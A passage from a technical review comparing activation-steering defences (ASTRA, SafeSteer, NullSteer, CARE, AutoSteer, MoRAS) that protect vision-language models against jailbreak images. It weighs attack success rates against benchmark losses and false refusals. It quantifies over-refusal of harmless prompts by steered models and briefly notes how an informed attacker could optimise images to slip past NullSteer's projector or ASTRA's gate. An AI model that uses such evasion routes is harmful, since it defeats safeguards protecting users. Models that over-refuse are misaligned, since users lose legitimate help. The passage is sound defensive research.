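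LLaVA-OneVision-7B's scores support the idea that steering degrades long answers most. Its MM-Vet subscores fell from 44.9 to 22.9 for writing and from 59.3 to 40.5 for recognition, while its score on ScienceQA, which is multiple choice, fell by only 1.7 points. Its maths subscore rose from 38.1 to 50.0, but so few MM-Vet questions involve maths that this is a gain of about three questions.

Steering can also make short answers worse. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the only model both studies tested, Park and colleagues found a drop of 0.8 points on MM-Vet, while Wang and colleagues found a drop of 2.07. On the yes-or-no questions of MME, the perception score fell from 1529.9 to 1371.8 out of 2,000, although the cognition score rose from 298.6 to 327.5. None of the original tests would have detected the fall in perception.

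False refusals seem to be a small part of the cost. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ASTRA raised refusals of safe prompts by only 1.4 points on XSTest and 0.8 points on OR-Bench. This fits the method, since subtracting v moves an activation away from the effect of a jailbreak image but need not move it towards an explicit refusal. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the steered MiniGPT-4 answers a request for a computer virus by saying that the image is not showing up, and the steered LLaVA-1.5 answers a request about tax evasion by describing a man on a busy street. Park and colleagues did not report refusals for the models steered at α = 50, so false refusals may be a larger part of the cost there.

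Tuning α for each model is hard to do accurately with a small validation set. Wang and colleagues validated on 50 MM-Vet questions, so a score near 33 has a standard error of more than six points, and choosing α on so few questions will often miss a loss of several points. Park and colleagues also needed almost eight hours to prepare ASTRA on LLaVA-1.5-7B, nearly all of it to generate the perturbed images. An operator who changes models has to repeat this preparation as well as the search for α.

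### From one direction to a subspace

ASTRA averages its 16 images into a single vector v. *SafeSteer* (2025) argues that averaging blurs together different kinds of harmful content and leaves noise in the result. Its method computes a new vector for every request and cleans it using several directions learned in advance.

For each request, the software first runs the model on the prompt twice, once as the user wrote it and once with a safety instruction attached. The difference between the two activations at one layer is the raw vector, which estimates how a focus on safety would change the model's activations. To prepare the cleaning step, the operator collects raw vectors from a set of harmful and harmless inputs, stacks them into a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the vectors are largest. The top few directions span what the paper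 calls the safety subspace. Using five directions worked best on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The software then splits each raw vector into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it, enlarges the first and shrinks the second:

v_final = γ_amp · v_inside + γ_sup · v_outside, with γ_amp > 1 and 0 ≤ γ_sup < 1.

Suppose the raw vector is (3, 4) and the subspace is the horizontal axis. The part inside the subspace is (3, 0) and the part outside is (0, 4). Scaling these by invented factors of 1.5 and 0.5 and adding them gives (4.5, 2), which points much closer to the axis than the raw vector.

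A small classifier reads the last token's activations in the final few layers and estimates the probability p that the request is harmful. The steering strength is

α = α_init · (2p − 1),

and the update is h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v_final/‖v_final‖. When p is above one half, the software also attaches the safety instruction to the model's response. When p is below one half, α is negative and the software steers the answer in the opposite direction, away from the effect of the safety instruction, with the aim of making it more informative.

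SafeSteer treats harmless requests very differently from ASTRA. With α_init = 1, the value chosen for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a request with p = 0.1 has α = −0.8, so its activations move by 80% of their length in the reverse direction. A request that the classifier considers certainly harmless moves by 100%. SafeSteer doesn't steer only those requests that it can't classify. A shift this large probably changes the answers, so the method depends heavily on the reverse direction being good for them.

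However, SafeSteer steers only the first tokens of the answer, and steering the first 30 worked best on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Steering more tokens generally strengthened the defence but hurt performance on harmless questions. This is some further evidence that steering the whole answer hurts ASTRA's performance on such questions.

### The claimed gain on harmless questions

*SafeSteer* claims in its abstract that the method improves accuracy on normal tasks by 1–2%. Its introduction makes the weaker claim that scores rise by that much or stay constant. The evidence for both claims is the scores of three models on MM-Vet, a benchmark of harmless tasks.

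| Model | Unsteered | ASTRA | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.1 | 25.3 | 29.8 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 23.3 | 19.7 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

Only LLaVA-1.5-7B improved, by 1.7 points. The other two scores fell by 0.3 and 0.1, so the table matches the introduction's version but not the abstract's. If the test used all 218 MM-Vet questions, 1.7 points equals fewer than four questions, and the net change would have to be about six questions, or 2.8 points, for a paired test to find a significant difference.

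The gain is also smaller than the difference between laboratories' scores for the unsteered model. Park and colleagues scored the same LLaVA-1.5-7B at 30.5 without steering, which is above SafeSteer's 29.8. SafeSteer also reports the gain on the model it used for sweeps to choose the layer, the number of directions, the strength and the number of steered tokens. It chose these settings using the MM-Vet score as well as the ASR, and picking the best of many settings on the same test used for the final score tends to inflate that score.

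The reversed steering could still have improved LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers. Its MM-Vet subscores rose from 17.0 to 21.6 for writing and from 15.1 to 19.9 for knowledge, as expected if the answers became fuller. But the writing subscore fell from 14.4 to 13.6 on MiniGPT-4 and from 49.2 to 47.4 on Qwen2.5-VL. Together, the results for the three models can fairly be read as showing no detectable loss on MM-Vet.

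An ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B shows which part of the method protects harmless questions. Each row adds one component to the row above. The ASR is an average over eight kinds of harmful input with 40 requests each.

| Component added | ASR | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 28.1 |
| Safety instruction on every request | 21.2% | 9.2 |
| Classifier decides who gets the instruction | 21.2% | 27.8 |
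| Raw steering vector | 13.4% | 28.0 |
| Subspace | 10.9% | 29.7 |
| Strength in proportion to risk | 5.9% | 29.8 |

The safety instruction alone cut the MM-Vet score by two-thirds, and the classifier restored nearly all of the loss without letting any more attacks through. The subspace added 1.7 points and lowered the ASR by a further 2.5. It may be a real improvement on the raw vector, but it accounts for a small part of SafeSteer's usability.

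SafeSteer therefore depends mostly on its classifier, which was tested only on easy cases. *SafeSteer* reports an AUROC of at least 0.993 on all three models. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a random harmful input a higher risk score than a random harmless one. The harmless inputs were MM-Vet questions and the harmful ones were jailbreak attempts, which differ in many ways besides harm. The paper reports no results on XSTest, MOSSBench or any other set of harmless requests that look dangerous. If the classifier labelled a question about killing weeds as harmful, SafeSteer would attach the same instruction that cut the MM-Vet score to 9.2 and also steer the answer towards caution. If it labelled a harmful request as harmless, SafeSteer would steer the model away from caution, which is worse than using no defence.

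The same table shows three more losses for ASTRA, of 2.8, 3.6 and 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues, Park and colleagues and *SafeSteer* together report eleven comparisons of ASTRA with an unsteered model on MM-Vet. The score fell in ten of them, and the median change was a loss of 2.3 points. These tests aren't independent, because they share questions and models, and the developers of rival methods ran eight of them. Most of the losses are also too small for one test to detect. Still, the score fell in nearly every comparison, which makes a modest real loss more likely than none.

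## Steering confined to directions that benign inputs do not use

ASTRA leaves a harmless request unchanged only if its activations happen to point away from a harmful direction. In a different approach, the operator records the activations of harmless requests, finds the directions in which none of them has any component, and makes the steering respond only to those directions. An activation with no component in those directions does not change at any steering strength.

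Sheng, Shen and colleagues developed this method for text models in *AlphaSteer* (2025). Zhu and colleagues adapted it to VLMs as NullSteer, published in 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. In their abstract, they claim "zero perturbation within the benign subspace". This is correct as worded, but the practical effect on ordinary harmless use depends on how much of that use lies within the subspace.

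### Finding the unused directions

Suppose the operator runs the model on N harmless inputs and records one activation for each at the steered layer. Placed side by side as columns, they form a matrix H with d rows, where d is the number of numbers in an activation. A direction x is unused if it is at right angles to every column:

xᵀH = 0.

These directions make up the null space of H. The projector matrix P keeps the part of an activation that lies in this null space and removes the rest. It removes every column of H entirely, so PH = 0.

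To find P, Zhu and colleagues compute HHᵀ, a d-by-d matrix with the same null space as H. If xᵀH = 0, then xᵀHHᵀ = 0. Conversely, if xᵀHHᵀ = 0, then ‖Hᵀx‖² = xᵀHHᵀx = 0, so xᵀH = 0. HHᵀ has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of each is the sum of the squared components of the benign activations along it, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no benign activation has a component along that direction. The eigenvectors with zero or near-zero eigenvalues form the columns of a matrix Û, and P = ÛÛᵀ.

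The steering update is

h′ = h + λΔPh,

where λ is the steering strength and Δ is a d-by-d matrix that turns whatever P leaves into a push towards refusal. If h is one of the sampled benign activations, Ph = 0 and h′ = h. The same holds for any activation in their span, which is every vector one can make by adding multiples of them. Such an activation has the form h = Hc for some list of multiples c, so Ph = PHc = 0. NullSteer intervenes at a single layer. If every activation that it handles during an answer lies in the span, the later layers receive exactly what they would have received without steering, and the answer does not change.

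Zhu and colleagues describe this as restricting steering to directions orthogonal to benign activations, which is slightly misleading. The projector acts before Δ, so it restricts what can trigger steering but not the direction of the steering. Δ can still move an activation along directions that harmless inputs use heavily, and a refusal may require that.

### Learning the push

To choose Δ, the operator also needs activations from harmful requests, the columns of a matrix H_m. AlphaSteer fits Δ by minimising

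‖ΔPH_m − R‖² + α‖ΔP‖²,

where every column of R is the refusal vector. The first term asks Δ to turn the unused-direction part of each harmful activation into that vector. The second penalises a large Δ, which would magnify small leftovers in harmless activations. The problem has an exact solution, so the operator does not need to train anything by trial and error.

The learned Δ responds only to directions that appear in PH_m, the part of the harmful samples that P keeps. NullSteer uses 96 harmful samples, so if each contributes one activation, there are at most 96 such directions, out of the 5,120 in a model with 13 billion weights. A new harmless activation therefore moves only if it differs from the benign samples in some of the same ways as the harmful samples do. Steering may well leave a picture of an unusual plant unchanged, but it is more likely to affect a picture of a toy gun,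 which may share some of these directions with the harmful samples.

NullSteer adds a third term, β‖ΔPH_m − V‖². Each column of V is the change in an activation caused by an image's most influential tokens, much like ASTRA's harmful direction. As printed, the term draws the push ΔPH_m towards V when minimised, although Zhu and colleagues say it discourages jailbreak-related directions. Their printed solution also attaches β to the size penalty instead of the fitting terms, so it does not minimise the printed objective.

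The code may well differ from the formulas. In an ablation on MiniGPT-4, the version with V but without the refusal targets R still cut the ASR to 8.57%, compared with 7.32% for the full method, which would be surprising if V pushed the model towards harmful answers. The sampled benign activations do not move whatever Δ is, since PH = 0, but Δ does affect how far all other activations move.

### A three-dimensional example

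Suppose each activation has three numbers and the two benign samples are (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). These samples span the horizontal plane, so the only direction they don't use is vertical. P therefore keeps the third number and sets the other two to zero, which maps both benign samples to the zero vector and a harmful sample at (2, 1, 2) to (0, 0, 2). If the refusal vector is (4, 0, 2), the matrix Δ must map (0, 0, 2) to (4, 0, 2), so it maps any vertical vector (0, 0, z) to (2z, 0, z).

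| Activation h | Ph | Move at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign sample (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | None |
| Benign sample (1, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | None |
| New benign request in the plane, (4, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | None |
| New benign request slightly outside it, (3, 2, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.2) | (0.4, 0, 0.2) |
| Harmful sample (2, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (4, 0, 2) |

The fourth request is harmless, and the part of its activation outside the plane is only 6% of the activation's length, but steering still moves it. At λ = 1 it moves a tenth as far as the harmful sample. The shift grows in proportion to λ, and at λ = 5 it is (2, 0, 1), which is 62% of the activation's own length. This does not contradict the theorem, because the activation (3, 2, 0.2) is not in the benign span.

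Adding this request to H would protect it, but the three benign vectors would then span the whole space. No direction would be unused, so P = 0 and steering would not move the harmful sample either.

A cut-off avoids this. With the third vector added, HHᵀ has eigenvalues of about 25, 3 and 0.013, and the software can treat the smallest as zero. The direction it keeps is almost vertical. The harmful sample still has a component of 1.9 along it, while the new request's component shrinks from 0.2 to 0.07. However, steering now slightly moves the sample at (2, 1, 0), which had no component along the kept direction before and now has one of 0.09. In general, the squared components of all the benign samples along the kept directions add up to the sum of the eigenvalues treated as zero.

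### What the guarantee covers

Any implementation has to choose such a cut-off. Sheng and colleagues keep the directions with the smallest p% of eigenvalues and use about 14,000 benign prompts, several times the number of dimensions in an activation of a model with 7 or 8 billion weights. With that many samples an exact null space probably doesn't exist, so p sets a trade-off. A larger p gives Δ more directions for detecting harmful requests but also lets harmless activations move more. Sheng and colleagues accordingly describe the steering vector for benign prompts as nearly zero. Zhu and colleagues describe theirs as zero, although their method also accepts near-zero eigenvalues. Their method section and supplement don't give the number of directions kept.

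Steering moves a harmless request outside the sample by a distance of λ‖ΔPh‖. This distance depends on how well the sample represents the requests that users will send, which cannot be proved mathematically. Sheng and colleagues tested this by removing the maths prompts from their benign set, and their coverage measure fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The other prompts evidently supply most of the directions that maths prompts use, but not all. An operator of a VLM has more kinds of input that they might leave out of the sample, such as charts, X-rays, screenshots and handwriting.

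The guarantee also applies to individual activations rather than whole requests. A model that writes a 200-word description produces more than 200 activations at the steered layer, and all of them must lie in the span for the answer to stay the same. Zhu and colleagues take a hidden state from each benign image-text pair but don't specify which token it comes from. If it comes from the last token of the question, the activations from a long answer may lie further from the span than the samples do.

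They support the claim with two-dimensional plots in which benign activations before and after steering overlap closely on all three models. Such plots can show that there are no large shifts, but they reduce thousands of dimensions to two and could hide a shift the size of the one in the example. Measuring ‖Ph‖/‖h‖ on harmless requests kept out of H would be a more direct check and would take only one model run per request.

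Activations from harmful requests can also lie in the benign span. In the example, steering at any strength leaves a harmful activation at (5, 2, 0) unchanged. An attacker who knows P could try to optimise an image towards such a point, just as an attacker can try to keep ASTRA's cosine below zero.

### Eight benign activations, or eight thousand

Zhu and colleagues varied N_b, the number of benign activations used to estimate the null space, on the 13-billion-parameter versions of MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5. Scores on MM-Vet and MMBench rose with N_b and levelled off once N_b reached about 8. They conclude that a moderate number of benign samples is enough.

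If N_b is literally 8, H has eight columns, so the benign span has at most eight dimensions out of 5,120 and the guarantee covers almost nothing. But according to the method section, HHᵀ is much smaller than H when d is much smaller than N_b. With eight columns, HHᵀ would instead be far larger, with 26 million numbers to H's 41,000 or so. The 8 may be in thousands or some other unit, or it may count inputs that each supply many token activations. The text gives no multiplier, and the supplement doesn't mention the number.

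If the number really is eight, there is still a plausible explanation for the levelling off. Activations cluster around a point far from the origin, and Zhu and colleagues do not subtract the average before computing HHᵀ, so the direction of that point has by far the largest eigenvalue. A handful of activations is enough to find it. Without the projector, Δ could respond to this component, which all requests share, and so steer all of them. Removing that component would probably bring most of the benefit, much as subtracting h₀ does for ASTRA. The remaining directions would then have little visible effect on tests of 100 or 200 questions.

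If the number is eight thousand, it exceeds 5,120, so the benign samples may leave no direction completely unused. The protection then depends on the unstated cut-off.

The experiment with N_b also comes closest in the paper to testing the projector P, since the other ablation removes terms from the objective and keeps P throughout. Zhu and colleagues describe the drop in scores at small N_b as minor. Either Δ does little damage to ordinary questions even with a poor projector, which is possible because it responds to so few directions, or MM-Vet and MMBench are too coarse to detect the damage.

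### NullSteer's harmless scores

The table gives NullSteer's results. The ASR columns show the lowest and highest values over four perturbation sizes, and the other columns show the score without and with steering.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, NullSteer | MM-Vet | MMBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 44.55–53.64% | 7.32–13.58% | 19.40 → 21.05 | 35.90 → 36.25 | 87.60 → 87.80 |
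| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.82–56.36% | 3.18–11.48% | 32.62 → 31.20 | 72.94 → 73.56 | 98.00 → 98.80 |
| Qwen2-VL | 67.27–76.36% | 4.21–15.82% | 49.13 → 49.02 | 78.00 → 78.82 | 73.60 → 74.50 |

Seven of the nine harmless scores rose and two fell. The largest change was 1.65 points, on MM-Vet, well below the six points that a test of this size can detect. The results agree with the theory, but they would look much the same if steering lowered scores by a few points.

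The comparison may not even be paired. All nine unsteered scores and all nine ASTRA scores match those of Wang and colleagues to the last digit. Zhu and colleagues probably took them from that earlier paper, because MiniGPT-4's answers vary between runs and a fresh run would be unlikely to reproduce its scores exactly. If they drew their own 100 questions from MM-Vet for NullSteer, or used a different version of the GPT-4 grader, the score differences are even less certain.

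The XSTest results are the most informative of the nine, and they show no rise in false refusals on any model. XSTest prompts have no image, whereas the benign samples were image-text pairs, so the prompts might not have stayed in the protected span. The lack of added refusals is some evidence that steering changes harmless activations outside the sample only slightly, at least for text. The paper has no corresponding test with harmless but alarming pictures.

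Two of the XSTest scores, 87.80 and 74.50, don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts. Each of the 250 prompts is worth 0.4 points, so the scores would equal 219.5 and 186.25 prompts. Averaging over four runs could produce both scores. The supplement lists the sampling temperatures and the number of harmful samples but doesn't mention repeated runs or a different number of prompts.

The same problem affects the ASRs. Only one of NullSteer's twelve values on the main test, 4.55%, corresponds to a whole number of the 110 requests. The 7.32% for MiniGPT-4 would be 8.05 requests, and no average over fewer than 18 runs would round to it. Zhu and colleagues may have used a different set of requests from the one they describe, so readers can't tell how many answers each rate is based on. This matters much more for the comparison with ASTRA, which NullSteer beats in all twelve settings by 0.45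 to 2.46 points (fewer than three requests in 110), than for the comparison with no defence, where most gaps are 40 points or more.

### Strength and informed attackers

Zhu and colleagues also varied λ on MiniGPT-4 with the smallest perturbation. As λ grew, toxicity and ASR fell markedly, while the MM-Vet score stayed stable. They conclude that an intermediate λ of about 5 best balances safety and usefulness.

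These statements are hard to reconcile. If more steering lowers the ASR without hurting performance on harmless questions, the best strength is the highest one tested. An intermediate value makes sense only if the ASR stops improving or something else gets worse. MM-Vet has so few questions that the curve could look flat despite a gradual loss. Under the formula, such a loss is expected for any harmless request outside the benign span, because its displacement grows in proportion to λ. But the flat curve does differ from the results for constant steering on the same model, where the MM-Vet score visibly fell as the coefficient grew.

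Zhu and colleagues used only MiniGPT-4 to test NullSteer against an attacker who knows the defence. At a perturbation of 64/255, the attack success rate was 49.1% without a defence and 19.3% with NullSteer. When the attacker instead optimised the images against the undefended model, the rate with NullSteer was 13.58%. They give no such figures for Qwen2-VL, the model on which ASTRA protected least against an attacker who knows the defence.

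NullSteer adds almost nothing to the running time. Qwen2-VL takes 27.66 milliseconds per token with it and 27.43 without, and LLaVA-1.5 takes 40.68 either way.

### Removing a harmful subspace instead

*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, another CVPR 2026 paper, presents a method called CARE, which finds the directions that harmful inputs use much more than benign ones and overwrites the activation there. NullSteer instead finds the directions that benign inputs use and does not steer along them.

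CARE measures how much each group varies. Let C_m and C_b be the covariance matrices of the harmful and benign activations. CARE solves

C_m u = μ C_b u,

where a large μ means that harmful activations vary a lot along u compared with benign ones. Suppose that harmful activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 9 along another, and that benign activations have variances of 50 and 1. The first direction has the larger harmful variance, but its ratio is only 2, whereas the second has a ratio of 9. CARE would choose the second, and so would tend to avoid directions that ordinary requests need.

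The software keeps the 256 directions with the largest ratios as the columns of a matrix U. It then deletes the activation's part in that subspace and puts a benign reference in its place:

h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h + βUUᵀh_benign.

It does this with separate subspaces for the image and the text, built from the one-eighth of tokens that seem most relevant. It then blends the two corrected activations, giving more weight to the larger correction.

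Unlike the null-space update, this update has no region where it is guaranteed to leave activations unchanged. A harmless activation stays the same only if its component in the subspace already equals β times the reference's. Benign activations vary little along these directions, so with β = 1 most should move only slightly. The paper sets a "projection strength" of 4.5. If that is β, a harmless activation identical to the reference would move by 3.5 times its component in the subspace.

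The paper tested CARE on ordinary benchmarks and on OR-Bench-1k, the harder prompts of OR-Bench. The table gives refusal rates.

| Test | Unsteered | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 0% | 1.6% |
| MM-Vet | 0% | 2.5% |
| MMBench | 0% | 0% |
| OR-Bench-1k | 15.09% | 21.9% |

With roughly 1,000 prompts, the 6.8-point rise on OR-Bench-1k is about four standard errors, too large to be chance. With CARE, the model refuses at least 8% of the prompts it answered without steering. The paper calls this a moderate increase without severe over-refusal, which is fair compared with AutoSteer's far larger rise on LLaVA-1.5-7B. But the refusals on MM-Vet matter as much, because the benchmark asks ordinary questions about images and the unsteered model refused none of them. Users would notice one refusal in forty, but it would lower a score near 60 by only about 1.5 points.

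NullSteer has no result on OR-Bench and CARE has none on XSTest, so these tests can't be used to compare their false refusal rates. Their safety results also come from different models. On Qwen2.5-VL, under an automated attack that perturbs the image, CARE cut the attack success rate from 60.63–73.32% to 3.31–11.17%, depending on the size of the perturbation. ASTRA's range in the same test was 9.47–17.54%.

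CARE also depends on its benign sample, because C_b determines which directions it avoids. The main version uses photographs from COCO. Adding 500 images from Flickr raised scores on all three general benchmarks, from 81.81% to 82.33% on ScienceQA, from 82.24% to 83.50% on MMBench and from 61.40% to 63.79% on MM-Vet. The MMBench and MM-Vet test sets have 200 and 100 questions, too few to distinguish either gain from chance on its own, but a broader sample would be expected to raise scores. COCO and Flickr both consist largely of everyday photographs. Adding harmless pictures that look dangerous would be a harder test, and the paper doesn't report whether a broader sample lowers the 21.9% refusal rate on OR-Bench-1k.

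## Deciding from each request whether to steer

NullSteer and CARE apply one formula to every request and rely on geometry to leave harmless activations unchanged. An operator can instead estimate how risky each request is, then steer only when the estimate is high or steer in proportion to it. Such a gate can miss a harmful request and leave it unsteered, or raise a false alarm and steer a harmless one.

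### AutoSteer's risk score and threshold

*Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoSteer, which combines a layer-selection rule, a small classifier and a component that produces refusals.

To pick the layer, they take pairs of sentences that differ mainly in whether they are toxic, and subtract the safe sentence's activation from the toxic one's. In a layer that represents toxicity consistently, these differences point in similar directions, so they choose the layer where the average cosine between the differences is highest. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B that is layer 20. They then train the classifier on 3,000 toxic requests from VLSafe and 3,000 safe examples that they constructed. It reads the activation at the chosen layer and returns a score s between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the request is toxic. The gate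 is

α(s) = 0 if s < τ, and α(s) = 1 if s ≥ τ,

with the threshold τ set to 0.5.

The refusal component works at the very end of the model. To choose the next word, a language model multiplies its final activation c by a stored vector e for each word in its vocabulary. When the gate is open, AutoSteer replaces e with e + εWe, where W is a matrix learned from toxic requests paired with a standard refusal, and ε, set to 0.1, is the strength. Since

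c·(e + εWe) = (c + εWᵀc)·e,

the effect is the same as moving the final activation by εWᵀc. When the gate is closed, the model runs as it would without a defence.

Wu and colleagues compared AutoSteer with the same refusal component applied to every request. The table gives their results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. ToViLaG+ is a set of toxic inputs that they split by where the toxicity is.

| Test | No steering | Every request steered | AutoSteer |
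|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, VLSafe | 60.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| ASR, ToViLaG+, toxic text | 44.8% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| ASR, ToViLaG+, toxic image | 70.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASR, ToViLaG+, both toxic | 30.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy, RealWorldQA | 61.8% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Accuracy, MMMU | 48.4% | 47.8% | 48.4% |

AutoSteer gets the same scores as the model without steering on both harmless tests, RealWorldQA (questions about real-world photographs) and MMMU (college-level questions with images). But steering every request lowered the unsteered model's scores by only 1.0 and 0.6 points, or about five and three questions in samples of 500. A gate that opened for every harmless question would therefore have scored almost as well, so these tests can't show how often AutoSteer's gate opened by mistake.

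The gate can also fail to trigger steering when it is needed. On Chameleon, a VLM with a different design, no layer gave a classifier that could detect toxic images paired with harmless text. AutoSteer cut the ASR on those inputs from 52.0% to only 43.7%, while steering every request cut it to 29.3%.

In Park and colleagues' tests, AutoSteer did much worse on harmless requests, most strikingly on XSTest, where it falsely refused many prompts. The training data may explain part of the difference. A classifier trained on plainly toxic and plainly safe requests has few examples from which to learn that a question about killing a computer process is harmless. XSTest prompts also have no images, unlike VLSafe's requests.

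AutoSteer's MM-Vet scores allow a rough estimate of how often its gate opens by mistake on ordinary image questions. AutoSteer changes nothing when the gate is closed, so nearly all of the loss in score should come from questions on which it opened. LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost 5.3 points. Each of MM-Vet's 218 questions is worth at most 0.46 points, so the gate must have opened on at least 12 of them, or about 5%. If the steered answers scored zero and the model would otherwise have earned its average score on those questions, the gate opened on about 10%. The same reasoning gives about 10% for Qwen-VL-Chat and 7% for InternLM-XComposer-2.5. These estimates assume that the unsteered answers and their grades would be the same in a repeat run.

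An operator who wants fewer attacks to succeed can lower τ. When Park and colleagues did this in their supplement, both the ASR on SPA-VL and the MM-Vet score fell. They plot the results without listing the values, and they kept τ = 0.5 for every model, as Wu and colleagues had. Both measures fall because τ doesn't affect how well the classifier separates the two groups, so lowering it steers more requests of both kinds.

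### Why most steered requests may be harmless

Most users of a general assistant ask harmless questions, so a gate with a false alarm rate of 5% can still steer more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful, and that the gate detects 95% of those and raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the gate steers 95 of them. It also steers 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so 84% of the 590 requests it steers are harmless.

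In general, if b is the harmful share of requests, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the harmless share of steered requests is

(1 − b)f / (bd + (1 − b)f).

| Harmful share of requests | False alarm rate | Harmful requests steered, per 10,000 | Harmless requests steered, per 10,000 | Harmless share of steered requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
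| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 10 | about 500 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 95 | about 50 | 34% |

AutoSteer's classifier was trained on an even mix of toxic and safe inputs, as in the first row. Wu and colleagues report accuracy above 98% for most layers of LLaVA-OneVision-7B. If the error rate were 2% on both harmful and harmless requests, and 1% of requests were harmful, about two-thirds of the steered requests would be harmless.

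Suppose that lowering the threshold τ raises detection from 95% to 99% and false alarms from 5% to 15%. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the gate then catches four more harmful requests and steers 990 more harmless ones.

The 84% figure applies only to requests that the gate steers. A typical user's harmless request still has a 5% chance of being steered, though the chance varies between users. The gate will rarely steer a question about the colour of a bus, but it may often steer harmless questions from a pharmacist, a crime novelist or a history teacher.

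### A signal that reflects the picture

When a user asks "How can I make the item in the image?", a gate can treat a chair and a bomb differently only if the model's activations reflect the picture. Park and colleagues checked whether they do in LLaVA-1.5-7B by pairing the question with 100 pictures of safe objects, such as chairs and clothing, and 100 of dangerous ones, such as firearms and explosives. They recorded the last token's activation at each layer.

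They measured separation with the Fisher discriminant ratio,

FDR = (μ_s − μ_u)ᵀ(Σ_s + Σ_u + εI)⁻¹(μ_s − μ_u),

where μ_s and μ_u are the average activations of the safe and unsafe groups, Σ_s and Σ_u are their covariance matrices, and εI is a small term that keeps the inversion stable. If an activation were a single number, the ratio would be the squared gap between the two averages divided by the sum of the two variances. With averages of 1 and 3 and variances of 1, it is 4/2 = 2. With variances of 8 it falls to 0.25, because the groups overlap more.

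For the plain question, the ratio was low at every layer, so the activations for a chair and a bomb were hard to tell apart. Adding a safety prompt, an instruction to refuse unsafe questions, did not help. Adding a one-sentence description of the picture raised the ratio, and adding both raised it further. Removing the picture but keeping the description lowered the ratio, so the description did not replace the image. The pattern held for a second set of object photographs and for pictures of typed instructions, such as steps for making pizza dough.

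Park and colleagues attribute the weak signal to attention. The text tokens drew little information from the part of the picture showing the dangerous object, and drew more once a description mentioned it. The ranking of the four versions is more reliable than the size of any one ratio, because the ratio depends heavily on ε when an activation has 4,096 numbers and there are only 200 pictures. Chairs and explosives are also easy to tell apart, so pictures of toy guns, kitchen knives or fireworks would show more about false alarms.

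A second measurement shows why the safety prompt alone is a poor way to decide whether to steer. It scored how closely the model's first few words resembled its usual refusals for the same pictures. With the plain question, safe and dangerous objects both scored near zero, meaning that the model was about to answer for a bomb as well as for a chair. The safety prompt moved both groups towards refusal. With the prompt and the description together, the dangerous objects moved a long way and the safe ones only slightly.

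### How MoRAS sets the strength

MoRAS uses that combination to estimate risk, then discards it and answers the original request. It proceeds in four steps.

1. The model writes one sentence that describes anything relevant to safety in the picture and reads out any text.
2. The software places a safety prompt and that sentence in front of the user's question, and the model generates the first three tokens of an answer.
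3. The software compares those tokens' probabilities with the model's typical refusal and converts the similarity S into a risk score r.
4. The model answers the user's original request, without the prompt or the description, while the software steers the first three tokens with strength r.

In the third step, the typical refusal comes from the model's average activations on 50 harmful text requests. For each word in the vocabulary, the software adds the word's probabilities at the three positions with weights 1, 0.3 and 0.09, so the first token counts most. It does the same for the typical refusal and takes the cosine between the two results.

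The risk score is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(S − S_b))).

The midpoint S_b is the average similarity over 100 calibration requests, and α is a scaling constant chosen so that r is 0.99 when S = 1. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, S_b = 0.712 and α = 15.955, which gives these values:

| Similarity to a refusal, S | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.712 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
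| Risk score, r | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The steering update at the last layer is

h′ = h + r(μ − h),

where μ is the average refusal activation at that token position. A request with r = 0.03 moves 3% of the way towards a refusal, and one with r = 0.99 moves almost all the way. The strength is graded, but the curve is steep, so most requests end up close to 0 or 1.

The midpoint depends on the share of harmful requests in the calibration set. If harmful requests average S = 0.95 and harmless ones 0.45, an even mixture puts the midpoint at 0.70, while a mixture with 10% harmful requests puts it at 0.50 and would steer many more borderline questions. Park and colleagues found that the MM-Vet score stayed between 30.3 and 30.5 when they used all 6,000 of AutoSteer's calibration requests or drew the requests from SPA-VL's training set, but they did not deliberately vary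 the share of harmful requests.

### What MoRAS gains and costs

The table gives the average ASR over five attacks, calculated from the published rates, and the MM-Vet score. The attacks are SPA-VL, FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, JOOD (which mixes harmless and harmful pictures) and images with perturbed pixels.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, AutoSteer | ASR, MoRAS | MM-Vet, no defence | MM-Vet, AutoSteer | MM-Vet, MoRAS |
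|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.3% | 27.9% | 6.7% | 30.5 | 29.3 | 30.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45.3% | 26.8% | 3.6% | 35.6 | 35.5 | 35.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 23.4% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 52.8 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 25.6% | 17.8% | 1.4% | 48.7 | 43.8 | 46.9 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 21.5% | 9.9% | 4.3% | 50.1 | 46.7 | 49.8 |

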